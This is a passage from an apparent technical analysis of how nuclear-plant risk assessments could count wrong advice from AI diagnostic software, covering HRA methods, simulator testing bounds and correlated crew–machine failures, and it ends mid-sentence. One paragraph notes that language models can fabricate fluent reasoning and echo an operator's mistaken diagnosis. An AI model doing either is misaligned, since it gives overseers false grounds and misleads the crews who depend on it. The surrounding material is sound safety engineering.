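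A crew that receives a diagnosis can go straight to checking it. The check is then harder because nobody has assembled the evidence, and operators may look mainly for the symptoms the diagnosis leads them to expect. Bye raises a related doubt when he asks whether people can oversee a system without insight into it.

The difference is one of degree, because alarms and calculated displays already do some of the crew's interpreting, and emergency procedures do much of it. But a procedure states its criteria. If it allows the crew to stop injection above a certain subcooling margin, an operator can check the reading against that margin. A trained model may give a diagnosis without stating any rule that the operator could check in this way.

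Operators can also compare gauges with each other. If one of three level gauges sticks, its reading will usually stand out from the other two. A diagnostic model, by contrast, may take all the gauges as input and return a single answer. NuHF-Claw, a support system tested on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), feeds 33 plant parameters to one classifier. Comparing the parameters would not expose an error in the classifier, because all 33 could be correct. A second copy would give the same wrong answer, and a different classifier trained on the same simulator runs might too.

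In NuHF-Claw, the diagnosis also triggers other software that matches the written procedure to the control screens, simulates the operator's workload and estimates the chance of human error with a method based on IDHEAS-ECA. A "safety gate" requires human approval when the estimated risk is too high. Automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors people make when they diagnose faults by hand, as Xiao and colleagues say, but only in the sense that people no longer do the task. If the classifier chose the wrong event, the later stages could guide the operator through the wrong procedure, and the gate might not require approval because the steps were easy to carry out.

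The correct gauges are also the crew's best protection against wrong advice. At Halden, the crews with the false "closed" indication had little evidence of the leak during the first five minutes. A crew that receives wrong advice while all its instruments are working can still see the true readings. Wrong advice may be the milder hazard in this respect, if the crew has time to make its own diagnosis.

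That protection weakens when the advice depends on a false display. At Crystal River, a model that used the spray valve's position light would probably have ruled out an open spray valve, and might have produced the crew's own diagnosis, that the water was cooling. The operators could then have taken the advice as a second opinion, even though it relied on the same false light that had misled them.

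### Reasons, and reasons to doubt

Unlike a gauge reading, a machine-learning recommendation may come with an explanation. Bye distinguishes between explaining a system's inner workings, which he does not expect to be possible for AI, and explaining the grounds for its conclusion, which might be. Knowing the grounds could help a crew catch an error. For example, if the software gives a falling steam generator level as its main evidence for a diagnosis, an operator can check the level.

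This works only if the stated grounds are the real ones. The *ATHEANA* page warns that a language model can invent its reasoning and still present it fluently, and that it may agree with an operator's mistaken first impression. If a supervisor types "Confirm that this is a steam line break", the crew's error may cause the model's error, and the reply will look like independent support. The operator's beliefs do not affect the output of a gauge or of a classifier that takes only plant data. Bye notes that developers can, to some extent, validate conventional machine-learning software to give the same output for the same input, whereas language models can hallucinate. An analyst should therefore treat the two kinds of system separately.

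Crews might also be more suspicious of advice than of a gauge. NRC's list of operators' informal rules includes "Believe your indications", which comes from training, and "Question diagnoses", which it gives as good practice. NRC's example of the second rule is undoing the last action if the plant responds unexpectedly. A crew that applied "Question diagnoses" to software would have a defence against wrong advice that it usually lacks against a wrong display.

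But NRC wrote the rule when crews mostly made their own diagnoses, and operators may not apply it to a diagnosis that appears on the same screen as instruments they trust. Teaching them to do so may not be enough, since some of the pilots who followed a false engine alert had said beforehand that they would not. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators alert by giving them good and bad advice in random order. In a simulator, this would resemble the instrument faults that trainers already use, but in a working plant it would create the hazard it was meant to prevent, and crews might start ignoring good advice.

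### When the accident causes the wrong advice

A wrong recommendation and a wrong display differ most in what causes the error. In the 2000 version of ATHEANA, the team looks for unusual plant behaviour in Step 6 and adds failed indicators in Step 7. This suits a random sensor fault. If the power supply to a radiation monitor failed last week, the monitor will be out of service whatever accident happens next, and the analyst can estimate the chance of such an outage from maintenance records.

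Consider a variation on the complex tube rupture at Halden in which a steam line and a steam generator tube break at nearly the same time. The steam lines close automatically, so no radioactive steam reaches the monitors, and they correctly read normal. Suppose developers trained a diagnostic model on simulated accidents that each had a single cause. Radiation readings rose in every tube rupture and stayed normal in every steam line break. The model will probably report a steam line break, perhaps with high confidence, because that is the closest match in its training data.

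The advice is plausible, since pressure is falling, the water is cooling and radiation looks normal. It is also dangerously incomplete, because a crew that accepts it has no reason to look for the leaking tube. Yet every instrument is working, and the software is running as designed.

The same accident is also hard for people. Half of the Halden crews missed the time limit for isolating the damaged steam generator. An ATHEANA team would therefore find the double break in Step 6, because it could confuse the crew, and might add the model's wrong diagnosis in Step 7 as a separate information failure. But the same plant condition that could confuse the crew also causes the wrong diagnosis. An analyst who treated the accident and the wrong diagnosis as independent might use the model's average error rate, say one in 1,000, and discard the combination as too rare, although the model would give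 the wrong diagnosis nearly every time that accident occurred.

In an ordinary tube rupture, by contrast, one monitor might fail at random, but the others would show radiation, the level in the damaged steam generator would rise, and the crew would be dealing with an accident it had practised. Most of the readings would also match the model's training data. Technicians can repair the monitor afterwards, so it will probably work in the next rupture. The model would repeat its error in every double break, at every plant that used it, until somebody retrained it.

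Operators and models may also be unprepared for the same events. NRC's list of conditions that can confuse operators includes events outside those that engineers have analysed and crews have trained for, such as a loss-of-coolant accident whose break size differs from the two standard ones (a 2-inch, or 5-centimetre, break and a complete break of a large pipe). A model trained only on the accidents in the plant's training programme will be weakest on these events too.

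A computer can simulate thousands of break sizes and combinations of faults, far more than any crew could practise, and a model trained on them might be correct in many accidents that would confuse people. This is the best argument for having such a system. Training on simulations reduces the overlap between the accidents the model gets wrong and those that confuse crews, but does not remove it. The developers still have to choose the combinations, and an error in the simulator could cause mistakes by both the model and the crews who trained on it.

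#### Can ATHEANA handle a shared cause?

A defender of the existing method can point out that accidents also cause display errors, as when a rapid fall in pressure boils away the water in a level gauge's reference leg. NRC anticipated such links, explaining in a passage about hardware failures that related or dependent conditions can strengthen a context without making it much less probable. The same reasoning would cover wrong advice caused by the double break.

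Analysts could also adapt ATHEANA's check on whether following the procedures exactly would cause harm. A written procedure is a form of advice, and that advice is bad when the plant departs from the assumptions behind it. The team could test a diagnostic model in the same way by running each deviation on the simulator, feeding the data to the model and recording the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis belongs in the scenario from the start, so the team doesn't need to add it in Step 7 as a separate event.

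This is a good answer, but it does not make the two hazards equal. An engineer who knows how a level gauge converts pressure to height can work out which conditions will make it read falsely. There may be no comparable calculation for a neural network. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) points out that current systems can have millions or billions of parameters, which makes their behaviour hard to predict and could lead to unexpected kinds of error. Testing the model on known deviations will show only what it does in those cases.

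The team would therefore also need a search that starts with the model. It would first ask what plant conditions could cause the system to give wrong advice, as the *ATHEANA* page suggests. The team could vary the simulated accidents until the diagnosis changed from right to wrong, then ask the plant's trainers which of those cases would also confuse a crew. If the model kept learning after installation, the team would have to repeat the work. Skogstad and colleagues warn that an analysis of a changing system soon goes out of date. A plant could avoid this by freezing the model and treating each new version as a design change.

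### HEART's most reliable operator

HEART, the older method that NRC's analysts used to check some of their figures, gives its lowest error probability, 0.00002 (2 in 100,000), for a task in which a person must respond correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system. By definition, the supervisory system in this category provides an "accurate interpretation" of the state of the system, so the figure doesn't cover wrong recommendations, even though the category otherwise seems to fit diagnostic software.

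HEART's multipliers cannot make up for this. If an analyst applied the full penalties for unfamiliarity, shortage of time and poor feedback, the result would be

0.00002 × 17 × 11 × 4 = 0.015

HEART's figure of 0.00002 would have to be multiplied by 15,000 to reach 0.3, the IDHEAS-ECA value for misleading information. If wrong advice misled crews 30 per cent of the time, a system that was wrong just once in 15,000 uses would add another 0.00002 to the overall error probability. A system that was wrong once in 100 uses would add 0.003, which is 150 times HEART's figure.

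A later review of HEART, co-written by its creator, Williams, does not settle the question. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts, as well as other sources. They found 160 papers that might add to what is known about HEART's task types and concluded that the types look well supported, but left the details to other publications. They also revised six error-producing conditions and added two, distraction and time of day. The revised condition closest to this problem is inconsistency in the meaning of displays and procedures, whose maximum multiplier they raised from 1.2 to 3. That condition might describe a crew whose software and procedure disagree, but not one whose software gives clear, consistent but wrong advice.

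HEART limits the 0.00002 figure to systems that provide "accurate interpretation", so a careful analyst would know not to use it when the advice is wrong. The analyst could instead use the figure for another task type, such as 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of understanding. But 0.16 would probably still be too low, because the error rate for someone struggling with a hard problem is closer to the rate without advice than to the rate when a machine has recommended the wrong answer.

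### Finding a place in IDHEAS

In IDHEAS-ECA, the natural entry for a wrong diagnosis is misleading key information, but an analyst could use the method's wording to defend at least three other choices, with very different results.

| How the analyst classifies the wrong diagnosis | Error probability for understanding |
|---|---|
| Key information is misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 |
| Key information conflicts, because the gauges contradict the advice | 0.05 |
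| The system's failure modes are not transparent to the crew | 0.002 |
| The diagnosis is a cue that needs no further interpretation | Left out |

The second choice is reasonable only if the crew is likely to notice the conflict. A value of 0.05 looks too low, because wrong advice misled more than 5% of people in every one of the experiments from medicine and aviation. The value for poor transparency is even lower, and it applies to a system that is hard to understand, not one that has given a wrong answer.

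The last choice is the most worrying. According to Xing and colleagues, a cue can be an alarm, an indication, an instruction in a procedure or a report from the site, and analysts should leave out failures of understanding if the task does not require people to integrate information. An analyst could therefore treat the diagnosis on the screen as a cue, assume the crew will read it correctly, and conclude that they have nothing left to interpret. Since misleading information does not raise the estimated probability of a detection failure, the calculation would then ignore the wrong advice. This mistake becomes easier to make as software does more of the crew's thinking.

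*Report 5* prefers IDHEAS-ECA to the other methods for AI advice, but two of its suggestions fit the method badly. One is to classify automation bias as a failure of decision-making. That category assumes the crew understands the state of the plant correctly, so it would suit a crew that knows a tube has ruptured and accepts bad advice about what to do next, but not a crew that has accepted a false diagnosis.

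The page also proposes treating failure to resolve a disagreement with the software as a failure of teamwork. But the method's teamwork category, its fifth kind of failure, covers only coordination between separate teams. Analysts account for communication within a control-room crew under the other four. The teamwork category might suit an expert centre that used AI and sent advice to the plant, which Bye mentions as a possibility, but it does not fit a panel on the operators' own desk.

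Even the best match, 0.3, is the same for a stuck gauge as for a diagnosis that comes with a confidence level and a list of reasons. It is also the same whether the correct readings are in plain view or missing. A convincing explanation should make wrong advice more dangerous than a stuck gauge, and a full set of working instruments should make it less dangerous, but nobody has measured which effect is larger in a control room.

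Skogstad and colleagues consider several existing places for AI in HRA methods generally, including the human-machine interface, task complexity and training. They add teamwork as an option if people ever come to regard an AI system more as a person than as software. They find that all of these options would have limitations, because the methods' developers did not set the values with such systems in mind. Ideally, they would create new task types and factors. A new factor would have a more accurate name, but without data on licensed crews its value would still be an expert's guess. Until such data exist, the 0.3 is a usable placeholder if the analyst gives it a wide range and explains where it came from.

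*Report 5* proposes new factors that include the reliability of the AI and the correctness of its recommendation. Like the chance of a stuck gauge, these two belong in the event tree, not in a multiplier on the crew's error rate. The report's other proposal, to add branches for whether the recommendation is correct and whether the crew follows it, is therefore better. Using both proposals would count the same problem twice.

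Separate branches also let analysts credit the software only where its diagnosis is correct. IDHEAS-ECA lets them reduce or remove a penalty when something makes the task easier, and a correct diagnosis might well justify a lower penalty for complexity. On the branch where the diagnosis is wrong, the crew still has to solve the original problem while the screen shows a misleading answer.

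## How could the frequency of wrong recommendations be estimated?

The most direct way to estimate how often a diagnostic model gives wrong advice is to run it on thousands of simulated disturbances and count the errors. This can work well for common disturbances, but rare accidents usually make up too few of the runs. The analyst then has to add other evidence, most of which depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

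### How analysts count instrument failures

For ordinary equipment, analysts can use the pooled failure records of US plants. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) compiled the industry averages in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, that update uses the most recent 15 years of data, a period long enough to include sufficient failures and recent enough to reflect current plant performance. NRC's plant risk models use the results as probability distributions, which represent the uncertainty in each estimate.

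A companion set of figures, also from Idaho National Laboratory, covers common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. Suppose a plant has three level gauges, each with a 0.001 chance of being out of order. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are out of order together is one in a billion. If 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables all three, the chance is 0.00005, or 50,000 times as high.

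Calibration errors can have the same effect, for example when a technician adjusts all three gauges with the same faulty test instrument. Bye notes that HRA analysts call latent faults that people introduce during maintenance "type A" failures. They estimate these as human errors made before the accident, and usually treat them as independent of whatever starts it.

Fire analysts already deal with false indications that the accident itself causes. Burning insulation can short-circuit, ground or break instrument cables, which may produce a false reading or alarm. Under the fire HRA guidelines that NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute published in 2012, analysts search the alarm and emergency procedures for steps where a false reading could prompt a harmful action, such as stopping safety injection. If they model the crew's first error and its recovery separately, they give the first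 error a probability of 1.0 unless they can justify a lower value.

In this search, analysts need to consider only one false instrument at a time to meet the middle level of the PRA standard issued by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. The highest level covers two at once. At the middle level, analysts may discard an action if only false readings of several different quantities, or from several redundant channels, would prompt it. They may also discard it if the procedure includes a check that would still work during the fire. According to the guidelines, a detailed review of the emergency procedures is likely to find few harmful actions, if any.

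A starting value of 1.0 would be a sensible default for wrong advice too, but the fire rules for discarding cases would not transfer. Those rules are based on the assumption that several instruments have to fail before a crew misreads several quantities. But one wrong diagnosis can lead a crew to misinterpret every quantity on the panel even when all the instruments are working. An analyst who applied the rules to diagnostic software could therefore discard the hazard before making any estimate.

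### Why a trained model has no comparable failure rate

Instruments drift, corrode and wear out, so it makes sense to count their failures per year. An unchanged diagnostic classifier gives the same answer to the same data on its first day and 20 years later. It errs only on some inputs, so its error rate depends on which inputs it receives.

In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted a standard reliability formula to a machine-learning model. The calculated reliability fell with every use. They considered this generally untrue, since software does not degrade with use, and proposed an estimate that stays the same however often the model runs.

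Counting a model's known flaws would not give a frequency either, because flaws can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Over 50 years, fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

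The same model can therefore be reliable at one plant and unreliable at another. If it misdiagnoses the failure of one type of feedwater pump, the error will occur only at plants with that pump.

Bye warns that AI engineers can be content with answers that are correct 94 per cent of the time, whereas acceptable failure rates in nuclear process control are around one in a million. The warning is fair, but not every support system has to be that reliable. Bye also says that what matters is how much of the safety case depends on the AI. If the PRA takes no credit for the advice and the crew has other ways to diagnose the event, the software can be less reliable, although the PRA still has to include the harm that wrong advice could do.

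### What to estimate

The analyst needs the probability that, in a given use, the advice is wrong, plausible and not flagged as uncertain. Call it q. It depends on the operating profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet:

q = Σ P(s) × P(wrong | s) × P(plausible | wrong, s) × P(not flagged | wrong, plausible, s)

Here s is a type of situation, such as a small leak with one pump out of service, and the sum covers all types. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a simpler quantity, the probability of misclassification per input, in the same way. It treats this quantity as an extension of the probability that conventional software fails on demand.

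Take the steam line and steam generator tube that break together. Suppose this accounts for one use in 10,000, and that the model is wrong in 90 per cent of such accidents. If 80 per cent of the wrong diagnoses are plausible and the software fails to flag half of those, the accident contributes

0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.000036

to q. A buyer comparing two products might want the total q. A PRA analyst needs the last three factors for each accident separately, here 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, because the event tree already contains the frequency of the accident.

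The analyst also has to decide what counts as one use. A model may update its diagnosis every few seconds, so an accident could produce one wrong diagnosis followed by hundreds of correct ones. Counting every update would then give a very low error rate, even if the crew had acted on the wrong one. A better method would be to count each disturbance once and record an error if harmful advice stayed on the screen long enough for a crew to act on it.

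### Simulator tests

If the model has an error probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 error-free runs, an analyst can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error probability is below about 1 in 1,000. A single error would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. If each run lasted 20 minutes and one simulator worked in real time, 3,000 runs would take about six weeks. Showing that the error probability is below one in a million would take three million error-free runs, or 114 years, though many computers running faster than real time could shorten this greatly.

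The bound applies to the whole mix of situations in the test. It is much weaker for any rare type of situation, as the table shows for 3,000 error-free runs.

| Share of the runs | Number of runs | 95% upper bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 300 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 30 | 0.095 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.63 |

A type of accident that makes up 1 per cent of the runs could therefore have an error rate of nearly 1 in 10 without contradicting the test result. If it made up 0.1 per cent, the model could be wrong about that type more often than right. One remedy is to give each important type of accident its own 3,000 runs and then weight the results by how often each type occurs. PRAs already contain much of the information needed for the weights, including the frequencies of initiating events.

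According to *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), this kind of testing needs many test cases, and they must represent the operating profile. Zhao adds that the system must not change during testing, and that someone must be able to tell reliably whether each answer was right. The last condition is fairly easy to meet in a simulator, because the testers chose the fault. They still need rules for partial answers, such as a diagnosis that includes the broken steam line but omits the broken tube.

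Test cases can be less independent than they appear. In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) simulated leaks, tube ruptures and steam line breaks at a pressurised-water reactor. They cut each simulation into five-minute windows that began ten seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared all but ten seconds of their data. This produced 2,511 windows, but the listed break sizes and locations imply only 81 simulated accidents. Kim and colleagues describe dividing the windows between training and testing. If they did so at random, nearly every test window overlapped with one used in training. Their models classified the accidents they had trained on with 100 per cent accuracy, but this is much weaker evidence of how they would perform on an accident outside the 81.

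Tests of language models also need to vary the wording of each question, because operators will ask the same question in different words. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test that always used one wording could miss most of this variation.

### Adding earlier evidence

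Bayesian methods let an analyst combine test results with what engineers already know. In the simplest version, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes for cars, the analyst begins by treating every error probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After testing, the estimate is

(errors + 1) ÷ (runs + 2)

The formula gives 0.00033 for 3,000 error-free runs and 0.031 for 30. These are averages over the possible values of the error probability, so they are lower than the 95 per cent bounds. With no tests, the formula gives 0.5, which is very pessimistic for most software but not for a model applied to an accident absent from its training data.

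Engineers usually know something about the software before they test it, but not enough to specify a full probability distribution. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let them state only the beliefs they can justify. The method then finds the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

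For example, suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the error probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and have no opinion about the remaining 10 per cent. Before any testing, the worst case for that 10 per cent is a model that is always wrong, which makes the chance of an error in the next use about 0.1. After 3,000 error-free runs, that case is ruled out. The worst case is then an error probability of about 1 in 2,200, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the runs could have produced no errors. The chance of an error in the next use falls to 0.00011. If the engineers had initially been only 50 per cent sure, it would be 0.00019, so with this many runs their initial confidence makes less than a twofold difference.

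The engineers' confidence matters much more for a rare accident with 30 runs. Engineers who were 90 per cent sure would get 0.0014, compared with 0.031 from the simple formula. Their evidence would have to justify that difference, and it may not apply to a trained model. Salako and Muhammad mention three kinds of evidence: successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. But Shorthill and colleagues assume that a neural network's function comes mainly from its training data. If so, checking the code would reveal little about its diagnoses. Successful use at other plants would help only if those plants had experienced the rare accident.

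The method is cautious in some respects, but its main results assume that the runs are independent. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

### Searching for failures

Developers often look for errors by testing the cases they expect to be hardest, so the share of failures in these tests is not the frequency of failures in operation. To estimate that frequency, the analyst weights each failure by the probability of that case in operation divided by its probability in the test.

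Suppose testers run 1,000 double breaks and 1,000 ordinary disturbances. The model is wrong in 600 of the double breaks and in none of the others, so it has failed 30 per cent of the tests. If double breaks make up one in 10,000 real disturbances, each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

600 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00006

The search gives a very good measure of the model's weakness in double breaks, but the overall error rate is less certain. After 1,000 ordinary runs without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.003, which is 50 times the estimate. Testers also need many ordinary runs to estimate the overall rate well.

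Reweighting works only if the testers know how likely they were to choose each case. A program that keeps adjusting an accident until the diagnosis goes wrong does not choose at random, so the failures it finds cannot be reweighted in this way. In a nuclear plant, the analyst can instead use the physical meaning of the inputs. If the search finds that the model fails for breaks between 3 and 5 centimetres wide, the analyst can estimate what share of leaks fall in that range. If the share is 4 per cent, and tests throughout the range confirm that the model nearly always fails there, those breaks contribute about 0.04 to the error rate for leaks. This is probably the most useful approach for a PRA, since the crew and the developers also learn when to expect wrong advice. It cannot account for failures in conditions that nobody searched.

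### Extrapolating from near misses

An analyst can also learn from correct answers by recording how narrowly the model got them right. Suppose a classifier's probability for the correct diagnosis exceeds its probability for the most likely wrong one by less than 0.6 in 100 of 10,000 runs, and by less than 0.4 in 10 of them. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 makes such runs ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the classifier will favor a wrong diagnosis in about one run in 100,000. Confirming that estimate directly would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

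The method's weak point is its assumption that the pattern continues. The pattern may continue for errors caused by noise, where a slightly worse reading makes the diagnosis slightly less certain, but it is likely to fail for unfamiliar accidents. Kim and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to give a wrong answer to an untrained input with nearly 100 per cent probability, so there may be no near misses to extrapolate from. An analyst should use the method only within a type of accident that the model has trained on.

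### Silent running and incident records

Before a plant shows the advice to its crews, it could run the software on live data and record the recommendations. This would test the software on real, noisy sensor readings without any risk of crews acting on a mistake. Within a year or two, it would give a good picture of how the software performs during everyday disturbances.

Serious events are too rare to use for estimating how often a model gives wrong recommendations during them. The NRC's 1992 estimate implies that roughly 20 to 27 events a year had significantly challenged US crews. At that rate, it would have taken 11 to 15 years to collect the 300 events needed to support an error rate below 1 in 100, even if every US plant had run the same model without showing crews its recommendations and the model had made no mistakes. The result would still be an average over many kinds of event.

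Once crews can see the advice, incident reports become a source of data, though they have the same bias as other event reports. Software has a large advantage over a gauge because it can save every recommendation with the plant data behind it. Analysts would then know how often the software gave advice, including when crews ignored it without reporting it. Someone would still need to establish what actually happened in each case, or at least in a random sample, because judging only the cases that crews complained about would miss wrong advice that everybody believed.

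### Asking experts

ATHEANA ranks expert judgement below operating data and calculations. Expert judgement calls for even more caution when the advice comes from a trained model, because few operator trainers will have seen the model fail. Its developers have seen failures, but mostly in tests they designed, and they have an interest in the result.

Experts are better placed to estimate other parts of q. Systems engineers can judge how often two faults might occur together, and trainers can judge whether a wrong diagnosis would fit what the crew sees. In a blind test, trainers could review recorded plant data with a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses and mark those they would reject. The share of wrong diagnoses they accepted would measure plausibility, which is better than asking for their opinion of it. Where the experts disagree about the operating profile, the analyst can calculate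 q for each version and report the range.

### Warnings that fail to appear

Many proposed systems would display a confidence score or warn the crew that the situation is unfamiliar. The analyst has to count the wrong recommendations that come without a low score or a warning.

*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) explains that an ordinary classifier trained on three conditions has only three possible answers, so it will assign a fourth condition to one of them. Kim and colleagues tested a remedy called OpenMax, which compares the network's internal response to a new input with its typical response to each accident it was trained on. If the new response is too far from all of them, the software reports an untrained accident.

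They trained models on two of their three accident types and tested whether OpenMax would flag the third. They repeated this with three versions of the network that differed only in one mathematical function.

| Accident left out of training | Share flagged as untrained |
|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 100% in all three versions |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 100% in all three versions |
| Steam line break | 99.06%, 89.38% and 37.77% |

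In the worst version, 62 per cent of the data from the untrained accident went unflagged, and every unflagged diagnosis was wrong because the right answer was not available. All the models were 100 per cent accurate on the accidents they had been trained on, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the difference. These were also the best results found by adjusting a setting to suit the test. Kim and colleagues point out that developers can't normally do this, because they have no data on unexpected situations. They suggest choosing the setting by leaving out each known accident in turn, as they did, but an unknown accident may be harder to detect than any of the known ones.

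The effect on q can be large. If untrained accidents made up 1 in 100 uses, wrong, unflagged advice would occur in about 0.0001 of all uses with the best version for steam line breaks and in 0.006 with the worst.

Shorthill and colleagues tested a different filter, which accepts a prediction only if it lies close enough to examples in the training data. The model estimated the peak fuel temperature in a simulated sodium-cooled reactor during a partial loss of flow, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C. In 255 new accidents similar to those in training, about 16 per cent of the predictions were wrong. The filter rejected all of them, along with 11 per cent of the correct ones. In hotter and colder accidents, between 21 and 24 per cent of predictions were wrong. The filter again rejected all of these, but it also rejected about 60 per cent of the correct predictions in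 the hotter accidents and 46 per cent in the colder ones. The aim was to test the filter, so the model's error rate is weak evidence of how accurate such a model could be.

The filter missed no wrong predictions among the 1.5 million in the test, but these came from successive moments in only 765 accidents. Even if the accidents were independent, they would support only the claim that the filter lets a wrong prediction through in fewer than about 1 accident in 250. Shorthill and colleagues also tuned the filter to reject as few correct predictions as possible while still catching every error in the training data. With this tuning, it let through about 500 errors in the new accidents by their count, although the 2 per cent rate in their table would imply several thousand.

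*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, a 2026 paper, applies a similar idea to a model that predicts how an accident will develop. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the model's error tended to rise with distance from the training data, so the software can send the most distant cases to a slower, more detailed simulation. Engineers then get a better answer instead of none, but because this is only a tendency, the model could still make large errors close to the training data.

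Failed sensors are a separate problem for these filters. In one of Shorthill and colleagues' tests, a temperature sensor drifted upwards by 0.1 °C a second during an accident, and about 65 per cent of the model's predictions were then wrong. The filter rejected every wrong prediction, but also more than half of the correct ones. A drift that fast adds 10 °C in 100 seconds, so the readings soon leave the range of the training data. A sensor that sticks at an ordinary value may never leave that range. The false "closed" light at Crystal River, for example, would have been within the range for a model trained on normal operation. Because a filter that measures unfamiliarity cannot be relied on to catch such false readings, testers should make each important sensor fail in several ways, including sticking at a believable value, and count the unflagged errors for each type of failure.

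Analysts should also avoid multiplying the model's average error rate by the filter's average miss rate. The model and filter often depend on the same training data, and an accident that resembles a familiar one closely enough to cause a model error may also cause the filter to miss that error. It is safer to test the two together and count wrong, unflagged advice directly. When the filter gives a warning, the event tree needs a branch in which the crew has no usable advice. These will often be the accidents in which the crew most needs help.

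### When the simulator is wrong or the model changes

Simulator tests measure errors in the simulator. A simple bound shows how much the mismatch between simulator and plant data, which Cho and Lee acknowledge, can matter:

error probability in the plant ≤ error probability in the simulator + probability that the mismatch changes the diagnosis

If 3,000 error-free runs give a bound of 0.001, but the mismatch could change the diagnosis in 2 per cent of cases, the total is 0.021. Another 30,000 simulator runs would hardly reduce it. The analyst would learn more by replaying recorded data from real reactor trips and equipment failures, and by varying the simulator's uncertain assumptions to see whether the diagnosis changes. Recorded data will cover few serious accidents, so the estimate of the mismatch's effect will remain largely a judgement for those accidents.

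Updating the model creates a different problem, because the 3,000 earlier runs tested a version that the plant no longer uses. Retraining it on double breaks might correct that error but introduce another in small leaks, which the old version diagnosed perfectly. Zhao therefore recommends tying each reliability claim to a particular version and stating in advance which changes will require a new assessment. For a language model, these include changes to its standing instructions and to the documents it can search. Changes to the plant, such as new pumps or procedures, also matter because they alter the operating profile even if the software stays the same.

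Repeating the old tests on the new version takes little effort and will catch many new errors. But if the developers used those tests to guide the retraining, a perfect score no longer supports the 3/n bound, and the analyst needs new cases. An analyst could give the old results partial credit, such as by counting 3,000 earlier runs as 300, which would support a bound of only 1 in 100. How much credit to give depends on how similar the two versions are, and there may be no good way to measure that for a neural network. The industry can average 15 years of pump failures because pumps change little in that time, but if developers retrain a model every year, analysts have to start collecting operating experience again each time.

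## How often would the machine and the crew fail together?

Multiplying the average rate of wrong advice by the average rate at which crews follow it will usually underestimate how often the machine and the crew fail together. An accident that causes the machine to give a wrong diagnosis, such as a break in both a steam line and a steam generator tube, can also leave the crew unsure enough to accept that diagnosis.

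### A formula from software engineering

Let m(x) be the chance that the machine's advice is wrong in situation x, and h(x) the chance that the crew follows it if it is wrong. (An earlier section used m for the share of people misled; here it belongs to the machine.) In any one situation, the chance of both is m(x) × h(x). Over the whole mix of situations it is the average of that product:

P(wrong and followed) = E[m × h] = E[m] × E[h] + Cov(m, h)

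E is the average over the operating profile. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if m and h tend to be high in the same situations and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Multiplying the two average rates gives only the first term. The formula holds even though the crew has seen the advice, because h(x) is already conditional on the advice being wrong.

The formula comes from attempts to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Engineers hoped that the versions would seldom fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that hope was too optimistic. They defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)²,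 and the average over all inputs is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise the two programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the teams never spoke to each other. In a small example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate that independence would give.

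*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions that teams write by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and a covariance replaces the variance. Since a covariance can be negative, two versions could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

A crew and a machine-learning model differ far more than two programs do, so this version of the theory suits them better. A negative covariance would require crews to trust the advice least in the situations where it is most often wrong. Training or a good warning system might bring that about, but an analyst shouldn't assume it. Even for software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify such an assumption in a real application.

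### An invented example

Suppose a diagnostic system meets two kinds of situation. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Share of uses | Advice is wrong (m) | Crew follows it if wrong (h) | Both (m × h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Unusual | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.0119 | 0.0775 | 0.0061 |

The product of the average rates is 0.0119 × 0.0775 = 0.0009. The true figure is

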